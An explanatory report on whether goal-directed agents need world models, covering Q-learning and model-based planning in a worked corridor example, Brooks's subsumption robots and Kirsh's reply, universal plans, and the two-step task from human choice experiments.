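# Model-free reinforcement learning agents and whether general goal-directed behaviour requires a world model

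## What model-free agents, world models and general goals are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Researchers divide the methods into two families. A model-based agent has a separate component that predicts the results of its actions, and uses the predictions to choose actions or improve its behaviour. A model-free agent has no such component and adjusts its behaviour directly from experience.

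Researchers have long disagreed about how capable a model-free agent can be. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that does well enough on a broad enough set of multi-step goals has a predictive model of its environment encoded in its policy, the rule by which it acts. "Model", "goal" and even "model-free" have more than one meaning in this dispute, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

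### A corridor with a slippery floor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of three rooms, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charging point in room 3. The state is the room the robot occupies, and its two actions are left and right. The floor is slippery, so an attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays where it is. Driving into an end wall has no effect. These probabilities make up the transition function P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and the action a. For example, P(3|2, right) is 0.8 and P(2|2, right) is 0.2. The only reward is 10 for reaching room 3, which ends the trial.

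The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent's task as finding a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises some long-run measure of reward. A common measure multiplies reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1 such as 0.9, for every step of delay, so that earlier rewards count for more.

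A value function gives the discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state. The best policy in the corridor is plainly to go right in every room, and under it the value of room 2 satisfies

V(2) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(2).

The first term covers the attempts that succeed, and the second covers the slips, which leave the robot in room 2 with one step lost. Solving the equation gives V(2) = 9.76, and the same reasoning for room 1 gives V(1) = 8.57.

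### Learning from reward alone

That calculation used the slip probability, which the robot does not have when it starts. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, gets to the same values without ever estimating it. The robot keeps a table with one number Q(s,a) for each state and action: its current estimate of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it changes a single entry by the rule

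Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ],

where r is the reward just received, max Q(s',a') is the largest entry for the room the robot has landed in, and α sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is the gap between what the step suggests the entry should be and what it is now.

Let α be 0.5, and suppose that a lucky earlier trial has left Q(2, right) at 5 and every other Q-value at 0. The robot goes right from room 1, arrives in room 2 and receives no reward. The bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so Q(1, right) rises from 0 to 2.25. Room 1 now has some value, although the robot has never received a reward there. Next, the robot tries to go right from room 2 and slips. The bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, so Q(2, right) drops from 5 to 4.75.

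The slip's only effect was to make one number slightly smaller. No entry records that going right from room 2 sometimes leads back to room 2. Kaelbling and colleagues report that the entries still converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The robot's policy is then to take the action with the larger entry.

Large problems have too many states for a table, so engineers train a neural network to produce the estimates. Policy-gradient methods, another model-free family, adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when the reward that followed it was better than a baseline and less probable when it was worse. These methods also don't require the agent to predict the next state.

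### Counting transitions and planning

A model-based robot in the same corridor starts by keeping counts. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) give the simplest estimate of a transition probability, which is the number of times action a in state s led to s', divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. If the robot has gone right ten times from each room and succeeded seven times from room 1 and eight times from room 2, its model estimates the probability of success as 0.7 from room 1 and 0.8 from room 2. The estimate for room 1 is too low, since the true probability is 0.8, but more driving would correct it.

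The robot can use the counts to plan, which means working out the consequences of actions before taking them. One way is value iteration, which the robot can do without moving. It sets both rooms' values to 0, then repeatedly recomputes each one from the model and the previous round's values, assuming it takes the best action in each room. The first round gives room 2 a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and leaves room 1 at 0. In the second round, room 2 rises to 9.44, and room 1 rises to 5.04 because its calculation now uses room 2's value of 8. After more rounds, the values settle at 9.76 for room 2 and 8.42 for room 1.

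If someone now moves the charger to room 1 and tells the robot, the model-based robot changes one entry in its reward table, plans again with the counts it already has, and turns round, provided those counts include moves to the left. The Q-learning robot has no reward table to change. Its values for going right stay higher than those for going left until enough unrewarded trips have lowered them.

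A model also lets an agent learn from less experience, but it requires more computation. Kaelbling and colleagues compare three algorithms on a grid world of 3,277 states. Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, took 62,000. After each real step, Dyna updates the counts in its model and uses them to revise many other entries, up to 200 in this test. It made about 3.06 million revisions in all, nearly six times as many as Q-learning. Prioritized sweeping, which directs the extra revisions to the states whose values are likely to change most, took 28,000 steps.

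Dyna uses its model to improve a policy, while the corridor robot used its model to plan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-based methods into these two kinds. The textbook also gives the standard reason for avoiding both, which is that an accurate model is often hard to learn when the system has many dimensions, behaves non-linearly or is partly random. These problems arise with a robot hand but hardly at all with a corridor.

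### What counts as a world model

Before computer scientists worked on world models, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world and try out actions on them first. The term "world model" is now used much more loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) finds it applied to predictors of future states, video generators and "implicit predictive structures inside large policies". *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) calls the definition unsettled, because some groups require the model to generate video and others require only that it predict a compressed representation. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow use in model-based reinforcement learning, where the term means a learned transition function and a reward predictor, from a broad use that includes general-purpose simulators.

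The most important of these ambiguities is whether a world model is meant for understanding the present situation or for predicting the future, a distinction made in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). A network whose activity reveals the position of every piece on a game board represents the present state, but it may not represent how a move would change the board. Richens and colleagues therefore reserve the term for an approximation of the transition function with a bounded error, meaning that for every state, action and next state, the estimated probability is within some ε of the true one. From here on, "world model" has that meaning, so a representation of the present state alone does not qualify. By this standard, the counting robot has a world model with an error of 0.1 in room 1, and a robot that only registers which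 room it is in has none.

### How an agent was trained and what it contains

"Model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent, though people often take it to mean that the trained agent contains no model. A network trained only for reward may still learn to make predictions because they help it earn reward. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines model-free learning as learning policies or values without explicitly constructing a predictive model. This definition concerns only training, so it is consistent with the same paper's acknowledgement that a policy can implicitly contain such a model. An agent can have a model in any of three senses, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

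An explicit world model is a separate part of the agent, built or trained to predict outcomes, that the agent can consult. The design documents or the code are enough to show that an agent has one. The model need not be learned. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, plans with the rules of the game, which its designers supplied. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, meaning that the agent can query any state and action, in any order and repeatedly. In the real environment, it has to continue from whatever state it has reached. They acknowledge that replay buffers blur the boundary. Many model-free agents keep such a buffer, a store of past transitions that they reuse during training, and it is close to a table of counts. Common usage still calls these agents model-free because no part of them was trained to predict outcomes, and this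 report follows that usage.

An internal world model is predictive information in a trained network's activations, although no one designed a part of the network to hold it. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information out of the activations. In the corridor, the probe would have to find that going right will probably take the robot to room 3, not just that the robot is in room 2. Because the probe is itself trained, it may have learned to work out part of the prediction rather than read it from the activations. Researchers therefore also alter the activations that seem to hold the prediction and check whether the agent acts as though the prediction had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this test risks circularity, because expecting a consistent response already assumes that the agent has something close to a causal model.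 Their objection concerns what the test can prove about agents in general. It is less damaging to a finding about one particular network, where the intervention could have failed but didn't.

A recoverable world model is a transition function that an outsider can compute from the agent's choices, whether or not the agent uses one itself. Suppose a robot in room 2 is given the goal of either going right and arriving in room 3, or going left and slipping. If it always picks the option more likely to succeed, its choice to go right shows that it is more likely to arrive than to slip when it moves. Longer either-or goals can narrow the estimate of that probability. The evidence for such a model is a procedure that takes only the policy as input and returns probabilities that match the environment's, so nobody has to inspect the network's internals.

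An agent can have an explicit model without a recoverable one, or the reverse. The counting robot has an explicit model, but if its only task is to reach the charger, it chooses "right" in every room. That is the best policy whether the floor slips one time in ten or nine times in ten, so an outsider watching the robot can't work out how often the floor slips. An engineer could also work out the best action for every goal in advance and store the answers in a list. A robot that looked up its actions in that list would have a recoverable model but no explicit one, and it would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

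### Three standards of goal-directedness

The least demanding standard is high reward on one task. The trained Q-learning robot meets it, and so would a robot wired to always drive right.

By a stricter standard, behaviour is goal-directed only if it adjusts when the value of an outcome changes. Moving the charger tests this, and psychologists run a similar test on animals by making a food unattractive and watching whether the animal still works for it. Plain Q-learning fails the charger test until it has new experience, and the counting robot passes.

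The most demanding standard is success on any goal drawn from a broad set. This requires a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Richens and colleagues build their set of goals from conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be one such condition, a sequence of them, or a choice between alternative sequences. The depth of a sequence is its number of sub-goals, so "Eventually be in room 3" has a depth of 1, and "Eventually be in room 3, and after that eventually be in room 1" has a depth of 2. The definition does not exclude model-free training, since an engineer can give a Q-learning network the goal as an extra input and reward the agent for reaching it.

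### Regret on one reward and on many goals

Each standard needs a way to measure whether an agent performs well enough, and theorists mostly use regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Regret usually concerns one reward function and accumulates during learning. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as the expected loss from following the learner's policies instead of the optimal one. If the corridor robot begins a trial in room 1 by driving left into the wall and then behaves perfectly, it can expect 7.71 instead of 8.57, a regret of 0.86 for that trial. Theorists add up the regret over all trials and study how quickly the total grows.

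The robot can keep its total regret low in this corridor with very little knowledge. Always going right has zero regret at every slip rate that lets the robot move at all, so a guarantee of low regret on this reward doesn't show whether the robot knows anything about the floor.

Richens and colleagues measure a finished policy, and over a whole set of goals. Their agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n, and for every goal in the set of depth n or less it must satisfy

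P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

In the either-or goal above, going right succeeds with probability 0.8 and going left with probability 0.2. With δ at 0.25, the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.6, so it has to go right. An outsider who knows δ and sees the robot go right can conclude that the floor holds at least 43 per cent of the time. This bound is loose, but it takes only one question and relies only on the robot's competence.

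Because the bound must hold for every goal, δ depends on the agent's worst goal, not its average performance. An agent that performs optimally on 99 goals but always fails the hundredth, which the best agent could achieve, has an average shortfall of 1 per cent but a δ of 1, which guarantees nothing. Zhu describes the aim of building generalist agents as high expected reward averaged over tasks and environments, and an agent can do well by that measure while failing some tasks completely. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) defines a policy's maximum regret as its worst case over a class of possible environments, whereas the 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies only the goal.

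### The question

The debate is about whether an agent that succeeds at a broad range of goals must have a world model and, if so, whether the agent uses that model or an outsider could merely compute it from the agent's choices. The best case against the requirement is that an agent in constant contact with the world can observe it directly instead of relying on a model, that accurate models are very hard to learn and their errors limit any agent that relies on them, and that agents trained without them already handle many tasks. However, a policy that does nearly as well as possible on enough multi-step goals must make choices that reflect the transition probabilities. The agent therefore acquires the information that a world model holds, even if its designer chose not to build one.

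## Brooks's robots and the case against representations

In the mid-1980s most researchers assumed that a mobile robot needed a model of its surroundings. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the usual design, called sense-plan-act. One program turned sensor readings into a world model, a second used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Modelling and planning turned out to be very hard, and so slow that the surroundings could change before the plan was ready. When a step had an unexpected result, the robot carried on with the rest of the plan, and researchers had to chase it to press the emergency stop.

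Rodney Brooks led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gat points out that in 1986 Brooks presented his design as an extension of sense-plan-act. By 1990 Brooks was arguing that a robot in close enough contact with the world has little need for traditional symbolic representations.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks divided a robot's control system by activity, rather than by function as sense-plan-act does. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes a system built in layers that each connect sensing to action and make the robot more competent. A robot with only one layer can already do something, so its builders can test it in a real room before they add the next. A sense-plan-act robot produces no behaviour until all its modules work.

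Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, also objects to the way programmers simplify the world before their programs deal with it. His example is a classic exercise where a monkey must use a box to reach some bananas. The programmer describes the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. To find out whether the bananas are rotten, the program would need a different description. The programmer has already decided which features matter, so the program only has to search for a sequence of moves. A robot doesn't have this help, because its sensors deliver readings rather than facts about boxes.

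Brooks's third argument appeals to evolution. He dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, fish to 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago. On these dates, evolution took more than 99.9 per cent of life's history to produce creatures that could move about and survive, and language and expert knowledge followed very quickly. Brooks infers that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can sense and act well. In *Intelligence without Reason* (1991), he adds that other animals still have much of the older machinery for sensing and acting, and that studying it may show how human thought could be organised.

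Brooks also considers the opposite reading, that evolution sped up because the use of symbols had evolved, so engineers should start with symbols. He answers that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That comparison is evidence only about the robots of 1990, and the evolutionary dates are weak evidence too. They suggest that moving and sensing were hard to evolve, but they don't show that animals move and sense without predicting anything.

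Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model" is his argument most directly relevant to world models. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it properly and often enough. This is persuasive for the present state, since a corridor robot that can see its charger does not need to remember where the charger is.

Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is less convincing when applied to the consequences of actions. A robot can test an action in a model without taking it, but testing it in the real world brings about the actual result. A robot at the top of a staircase can sense the edge but not what would happen if it drove over it. To avoid falling, it needs either a prediction or a reflex built in by a designer who already knows it would fall.

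### What Brooks rejected and what he allowed

Brooks rejected the use of a central, general-purpose description of the world, made of symbols for individual things that a reasoning program could manipulate. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground using many separate circuits that connected its sensors directly to its motors. It kept no record of the position of its body or even of a single leg, whereas a conventional controller would track the body's position and convert each planned movement into instructions for the legs.

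Brooks did allow his robots to store information. Squirt, a robot of about 50 grams, hid in dark corners. When it heard a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it moved towards the source of the noise, so it had to store the direction during the silence. Brooks himself uses the term "internal representation" for the way another of his robots turned sonar echoes into forces.

Brooks also included maps in his plans from the start. An early version of the 1986 paper, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), lists eight activities for successive layers: avoiding objects, wandering, exploring, building maps, monitoring changes, identifying objects, planning changes to the world and reasoning about how objects behave. But Brooks rejected a separate planner. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, he writes that planning and learning do not appear as modules but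 that an observer can see them happening in the complete system. This use of "planning" is looser than working out the consequences of actions beforehand, because a robot can take a sensible route without doing that.

Brooks mostly rejected representations of the present state, which are not world models by the definition in the previous section and so fall outside the dispute about world models. He comes closest to rejecting a transition function when he praises one of his robots for having "no need to set up internal expectations" about what will happen next. How much a robot can do without such expectations depends on its task, and his robots had quite different tasks.

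### Allen

Allen, the first of Brooks's robots, had sonar range sensors and could measure how far its wheels had taken it. Brooks named its design the subsumption architecture. Each layer of control is a network of finite state machines, simple devices with a few states that switch between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. A higher layer takes control by replacing the messages on a lower layer's wire with its own, which is called suppression. Each suppressing message works for only two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a layer that stops sending them soon loses control.

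Allen's first layer avoided objects. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance. A wall one metre to the left would push Allen to the right four times as strongly as a chair two metres ahead would push it backwards. Allen added up the forces and, if the total was large enough, moved in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurried away.

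The second layer made Allen wander by picking a random heading about every ten seconds and adding it to the forces from obstacles. The sum replaced the first layer's command, but the reflex that stopped the robot kept working.

The third layer made the robot explore. It used sonar to find distant places and steered the robot towards them, replacing the random heading. The robot did not follow the new heading exactly, because the forces from obstacles still pushed it aside. The third layer measured where the robot had actually gone and sent a correction, without trying to predict these detours. Because of this feedback, it did not need a model of the lower layers, and it coped equally well with a moving chair or a person in the way.

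Allen needed very little memory for this, only a heading kept for some seconds and some measure of its progress towards the place it had picked. It behaved as if it had goals, but its builders had fixed all of them, and the layers that Brooks describes gave a person no way to set a destination.

### Herbert

Herbert, a far more ambitious robot, wandered around the laboratory's offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser scanner that produced a depth image of 256 by 32 pixels every second, and an arm with simple sensors on the hand. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes how Herbert used more than 40 independent behaviours, spread over 24 small processors, to find the cans, pick them up and bring them home with the help of a compass.

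These behaviours did not send each other messages. The laser can-finder turned the robot until its arm was lined up with a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The arm searched until its own sensors found the can, then lowered the hand so that the fingers were on either side of it. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the arm pulled back as soon as the hand had grasped something.

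Each step was a response to what the previous step had done to the world, although the whole sequence looks like the execution of a plan. Brooks notes as an advantage that if someone put a can in Herbert's hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back just as if the robot had found the can itself. A robot following a plan would have needed a step for this case or would have had to plan again.

The method works only if the world looks different whenever the robot should do something different. Herbert's arm could not detect whether the wheels had stopped in front of a can or for another reason. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried to build a controller this way and found that very similar states of the world could require different responses depending on context. Gat also says that there is no record of Herbert performing a complete can-retrieval task without a fault, and that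 no later subsumption robot matched its abilities.

The lack of a model does not explain all of this. In the same period Gat worked on two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, that fetched small objects and ran many dozens of trials without failing. They too had a layered controller and no planner, although their higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. Their task was easier than Herbert's, since Herbert had to find its cans with a laser vision system, but a robot without a planner can therefore fetch things reliably. To send any of the three for something else, an engineer would have had to rewrite its program.

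### From wired reflexes to trained policies

People designed every reflex in Brooks's robots and decided which layer should override which, so the robots did not learn these behaviours from reward. A model-free agent, by contrast, starts with a policy that does almost nothing useful and improves it by trial and error.

Like Brooks's robots, however, a trained Q-learning robot goes from observation to action without using a separate component to predict what would happen, and it can recover from a slip because it looks again before the next step. If Herbert shows that a policy of this kind can produce a long sequence of useful actions, then a trained policy can too. Model-free learning also supplies a way to automate the construction of behaviours, which until then had to be written by hand and which Brooks lists among the problems his approach still had to solve.

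Two of Brooks's conclusions do not carry over to model-free agents. First, engineers who have wired a robot themselves know that no part of it holds an expectation, because they would have had to put it there. A neural network trained on millions of trials may have formed one without anyone intending it, so the absence of a predictive component in its design proves much less. Second, Herbert relied on knowledge its programmer already had. Its arm started when the wheels stopped because the programmer had worked out that this usually meant a can was within reach, and the robot was given only the resulting rule. Herbert is therefore evidence that a robot can act without predicting, but not that a policy can be produced without any knowledge of how the world works.

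Brooks has kept to the main idea. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) discussed a recent post on what is now called embodied AI, in which Brooks republished his 2011 paper "The Case for Embodied Intelligence". In the paper, he argued that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world. This is compatible with learned world models, since a robot that acts in the world all day collects the experience it would need to learn one.

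### Kirsh's objection

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh wrote the best-known reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), which appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's essay "Intelligence without Representation". Kirsh takes Brooks to be claiming that perhaps 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, meaning representations that a creature can recombine to think about things not in front of it.

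Kirsh accepts some of this argument. He says a jigsaw puzzle is mostly a perceptual task, although it looks like an intellectual one. A player who looks at the right corner of the right piece can see whether it fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. He calls this kind of behaviour situation-determined. It works where the creature can perceive enough to choose an action and no locally sensible action has irreversibly bad effects later.

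Many ordinary tasks fail this test, and Kirsh lists five kinds. The first requires predicting the behaviour of other agents. The second requires responding to something the agent cannot sense, such as taking precautions against a future danger. The third requires an objective view of the situation, as when a cook follows a new recipe or takes advice. The fourth is problem-solving, such as working out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs. The fifth is creative activity that no stimulus triggers, including much of language. Making tea for guests combines several of these. Pouring and stirring may be situation-determined, but someone has to count the guests, check that there is enough water and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour.

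Brooks's general reply to such lists is that nobody dismisses a medical diagnosis program because it can't climb mountains, so nobody should dismiss his robots because they can't yet do some other task. He also complains of "puzzlitis", the habit of testing a system on obscure cases that rarely come up in practice. The first argument is a request for patience, without evidence that the method will extend to the harder tasks. The second doesn't apply here, because making tea is an ordinary task.

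Brooks has a better answer, that many of these tasks require only memory or preparation. Gat distinguishes stored information about the past from predictions about the future. A robot whose sonar briefly loses sight of a wall should remember that the wall was there a moment ago, which takes only one register. A robot that must charge before nightfall doesn't have to foresee the night if its designer has wired it to look for the charger when the light fades. Kirsh himself allows that a creature may be "pre-tuned to the future", and that linked finite state machines might cope when the future depends in a simple way on what the creature perceives now.

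He doubts that this works when some possible futures call for one action and others for the opposite, because the creature then has to weigh them against each other. His example is a radio repairman whose standard fixes have not worked. A silent radio can have many causes, each with its own remedy, so the repairman has to reason about how the radio works. A designer could in principle wire in a response to every fault, but the number of states would be vast, and the designer would have needed a model of the radio to work them out.

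Kirsh makes a similar point about desires, describing Brooks's robots as having a refrigerator model of desire. The creature looks in the refrigerator and picks the food that meets its strongest need. A person who turns down an unappetising breakfast to have a five-course lunch is weighing a meal that is not in the refrigerator. In reinforcement learning, a value function can settle this choice without predicting the meal, because it assigns a high value to the option that leads to the lunch. But that value reflects one fixed set of preferences, and it becomes wrong if the person has to fast before an operation.

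His argument is therefore strongest when applied to creatures that have to serve changing goals in a world too varied for their designers to foresee. For a fixed task, he shows only that the prepared answers may take up an enormous amount of space. Artificial intelligence researchers argued separately in the late 1980s over how much space such answers need.

### How large a table of reactions must be

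In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed what he called universal plans. A program works out in advance the right action for every situation that could arise in a given task, and the robot then only has to look up the action for its current situation. The plan has an entry for every outcome of every action, so the robot can respond to any of them.

Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that such plans are too large. A robot with 20 yes-or-no sensors can receive 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, combinations of readings, and a complete table has a row for each. Every further sensor doubles the number of rows. If Herbert's 30 infrared sensors each gave only a yes or a no, a full table would have over a billion rows, even without the laser image.

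The objection applies even if the plan isn't written as a table. Suppose the 20-sensor robot has two possible actions, so that each row holds one bit and the complete table is a string of 1,048,576 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one table in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the table itself. For a table chosen at random, a circuit or formula is therefore very unlikely to save a useful amount of space.

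David Chapman replied, also in 1989, that real tasks have structure that a robot can exploit, unlike random tables. If three of the 20 sensors face forwards and the robot must stop whenever any of them detects something, the table has 917,504 rows for "stop" and 131,072 for "go", but a single logic gate with three inputs can replace it.

Brooks's robots compress their tables in this way. Each behaviour reads a few signals and ignores the rest, and when behaviours conflict, one suppresses another. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four one-bit sensors each, avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a 256-gate chip. Ginsberg is right about the worst case, but Chapman is closer to the truth about the tasks engineers choose.

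Compression doesn't solve two other problems Gat describes, which concern information rather than size. A robot often can't tell which state it is in, particularly when something has gone wrong, and a table of reactions ignores what the robot has already done. Adding inputs can let the table take history into account, but this makes it larger. The 20-sensor robot's table would need about 1.1 trillion rows to cover the previous set of readings as well as the present one.

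The goal can also be an input. For example, a robot may have to travel from any of 50 landmarks in an office to any other. A table of reactions for this task has 2,450 entries, one for each pair of start and destination, each giving the first landmark to go to. If every landmark has three neighbours, the office has only 75 direct connections, and the robot could work out all 2,450 entries from those. A list of the connections is a compressed form of the table, and it is also a simple world model. Brooks's own laboratory built a robot with such a list.

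### Toto

Maja Mataric's robot Toto had a ring of 12 sonars and a compass. Her *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990) describes the robot's three layers. The lowest was a set of reflex-like rules that together made the robot follow walls and the edges of objects. The second picked out landmarks, such as a wall or a corridor, from the way the robot was moving. The third built a map of the landmarks.

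Toto's map consisted of many identical behaviours. When the robot met a new landmark, a free behaviour stood for that place from then on. Behaviours that stood for adjacent places formed links with each other. Each became more active when the robot's readings matched its own landmark, so the most active one showed where Toto was.

A person could choose a destination landmark by pressing a button on the robot. The behaviour for that landmark then sent a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on until it reached the behaviour for Toto's present position. The robot set off in the direction the signal had come from, and the process continued as it moved. Toto could compute the best route by either number of landmarks or distance. For example, a route along a single 40-foot corridor has fewer landmarks than one along two walls of 10 and 12 feet, but the second route is shorter. *Integration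 of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* describes more than 40 trials in a cluttered office over two months.

Brooks counts Toto as a success for his approach, and in one respect he is right, because Toto showed that a robot can find its way without a central store of symbols. It also had no separate planner, and no part of it ever held a complete route. Its map was built from the same kind of components that steered it around chairs.

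Toto does not support the stronger idea that the world can serve as its own model. Its sonars could not detect a landmark at the other end of the building, so it had to store what it had learned on earlier trips to know which way to turn. Its links represented more than the present state, because they recorded which place it would reach if it left its current landmark in a certain direction. They formed a coarse transition function without probabilities, which Toto used to choose its actions. By the terms of the previous section, Toto had an explicit world model, even though it was spread over many components. An outsider could have recovered much of it by pressing each button in turn and noting which way the robot set off.

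Brooks's own account of Toto's development supports this reading. The first version of Toto could already build a map and find a path. Mataric then added expectations about which landmark should come next, which allowed the robot to detect that it was lost and find its place on the map again. Brooks thus praises Herbert for having no expectations and, a few pages later in the same paper, reports that expectations made Toto more competent. Herbert was looking for any can, so a wrong turn would probably lead to one too, whereas Toto had to reach the one place that someone had asked for.

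Tooth and Rocky III had the same problem. They were reliable, but nobody could give them a new task without rewriting the program. Gat reports that around 1991 at least three groups independently found much the same solution. They kept a fast reactive controller, added a slow planner, and put a third component between them to select which behaviour ran when. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of the groups.

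In these cases, reflexes and constant sensing were enough for one fixed task, at least when the task was simple. When the designers wanted a robot that would go wherever it was told, they gave it a model, a record of what leads to what. This shows what they found practical, but it does not prove that a robot must have a model to take orders, since a large enough table of reactions might also have worked.

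## Habits, plans and the two-step task

Mataric knew that Toto had a map because she had built the robot. Psychologists don't have that knowledge of a rat's design, so they need a test of behaviour. They call an action goal-directed if the animal takes it because it predicts what the action will bring, and habitual if the animal repeats it because it was rewarded before. The two often look the same, since a rat that presses a lever for food may be doing either.

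### Spoiling the reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard test, outcome devaluation, in experiments with rats in the early 1980s. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make it averse to the food, usually by pairing the food with illness away from the lever. Finally, they put the rat back with the lever and count its presses without giving it any food. They withhold the food because the rat could otherwise learn by tasting it that pressing was no longer worthwhile, without predicting anything.

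*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours, and the experimenters spoil only one flavour. The other lever is a control, because a rat that has been ill might press both levers less.

Suppose each press delivers a pellet half the time and a pellet of either flavour is worth 1 to the rat. A model-free learner finishes training with a stored value of 0.5 for each lever. The illness then lowers the worth of the left lever's flavour to −1. Neither stored value changes, because the illness didn't follow a press, so the learner keeps pressing both levers equally. A learner with a model has instead stored the probability, 0.5, that each lever produces its flavour. It multiplies this by the flavour's current worth and gets −0.5 for the left lever and 0.5 for the right.

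Akam and colleagues report that real animals adjust to the devaluation when they have learned an action recently, but may carry on as before after extensive training under suitable conditions. The two kinds of behaviour depend on different sets of brain regions. A rat's behaviour on a single lever can change from one kind to the other with practice, so it makes little sense to ask whether the rat is model-based in general.

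### The two-step task

Devaluation happens once per animal, so it gives very little data. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that changes the value of the outcomes a little on every trial. Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner.

Each trial has two steps. The participant first chooses between two options, A and B. The experimenters labelled these with Tibetan characters so that the labels would mean nothing to participants. Option A leads to state X 70 per cent of the time and to state Y 30 per cent of the time, and option B does the reverse. The states appear as different colours on the screen. In each state the participant chooses again between two options, and this second choice either pays money or doesn't.

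The 70/30 transition probabilities stay fixed. The chance of payment for each of the four final options drifts randomly between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants have to keep learning which is best. Daw and colleagues told them beforehand that the transitions were fixed and that each first option led mainly to one state, but not which one.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each state has a single value. The participant chooses A, reaches Y by the rare transition and receives a reward of 1. A simple model-free learner credits the reward to the option it chose, so A is now worth 0.5, B is still worth 0, and the learner chooses A again.

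A model-based learner credits the reward to state Y, which is now worth 0.5, and then works out the options from the transition probabilities:

A = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

B = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

It switches to B, an option that has never earned it anything, because B is the better way to get back to Y.

An unrewarded trial reverses both responses. If every value starts at 0.5 and the same rare transition ends without reward, the model-free learner lowers A to 0.25 and switches to B. The model-based learner lowers Y to 0.25, which leaves A at 0.425 and B at 0.325, so it stays with A. After a common transition, the two learners make the same choice. The strategies can therefore be distinguished by how reward affects the next first choice. Reward makes a model-free learner more likely to repeat its first choice whatever the transition was, while it makes a model-based learner more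 likely to do so after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

### What people did

As a group, the participants showed both signatures. Reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The overall effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 participants, the dependence on the transition was clear in 10, and both were clear in seven. Daw and colleagues then fitted a learner that takes a weighted average of the values from the two strategies. For the median participant, the model-based values had 39 per cent of the weight and the model-free values had 61 per cent.

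Researchers had associated activity in the ventral striatum with model-free learning, because it tracks the gap between expected and received reward. Surprisingly, the brain scans in this experiment showed that the expectations behind that activity were partly model-based, and more so in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues suggest that predictions from a model may train the model-free system, which would then store the results of planning and could use them later without planning again. If so, even a clearly model-based pattern of choices may come from earlier planning.

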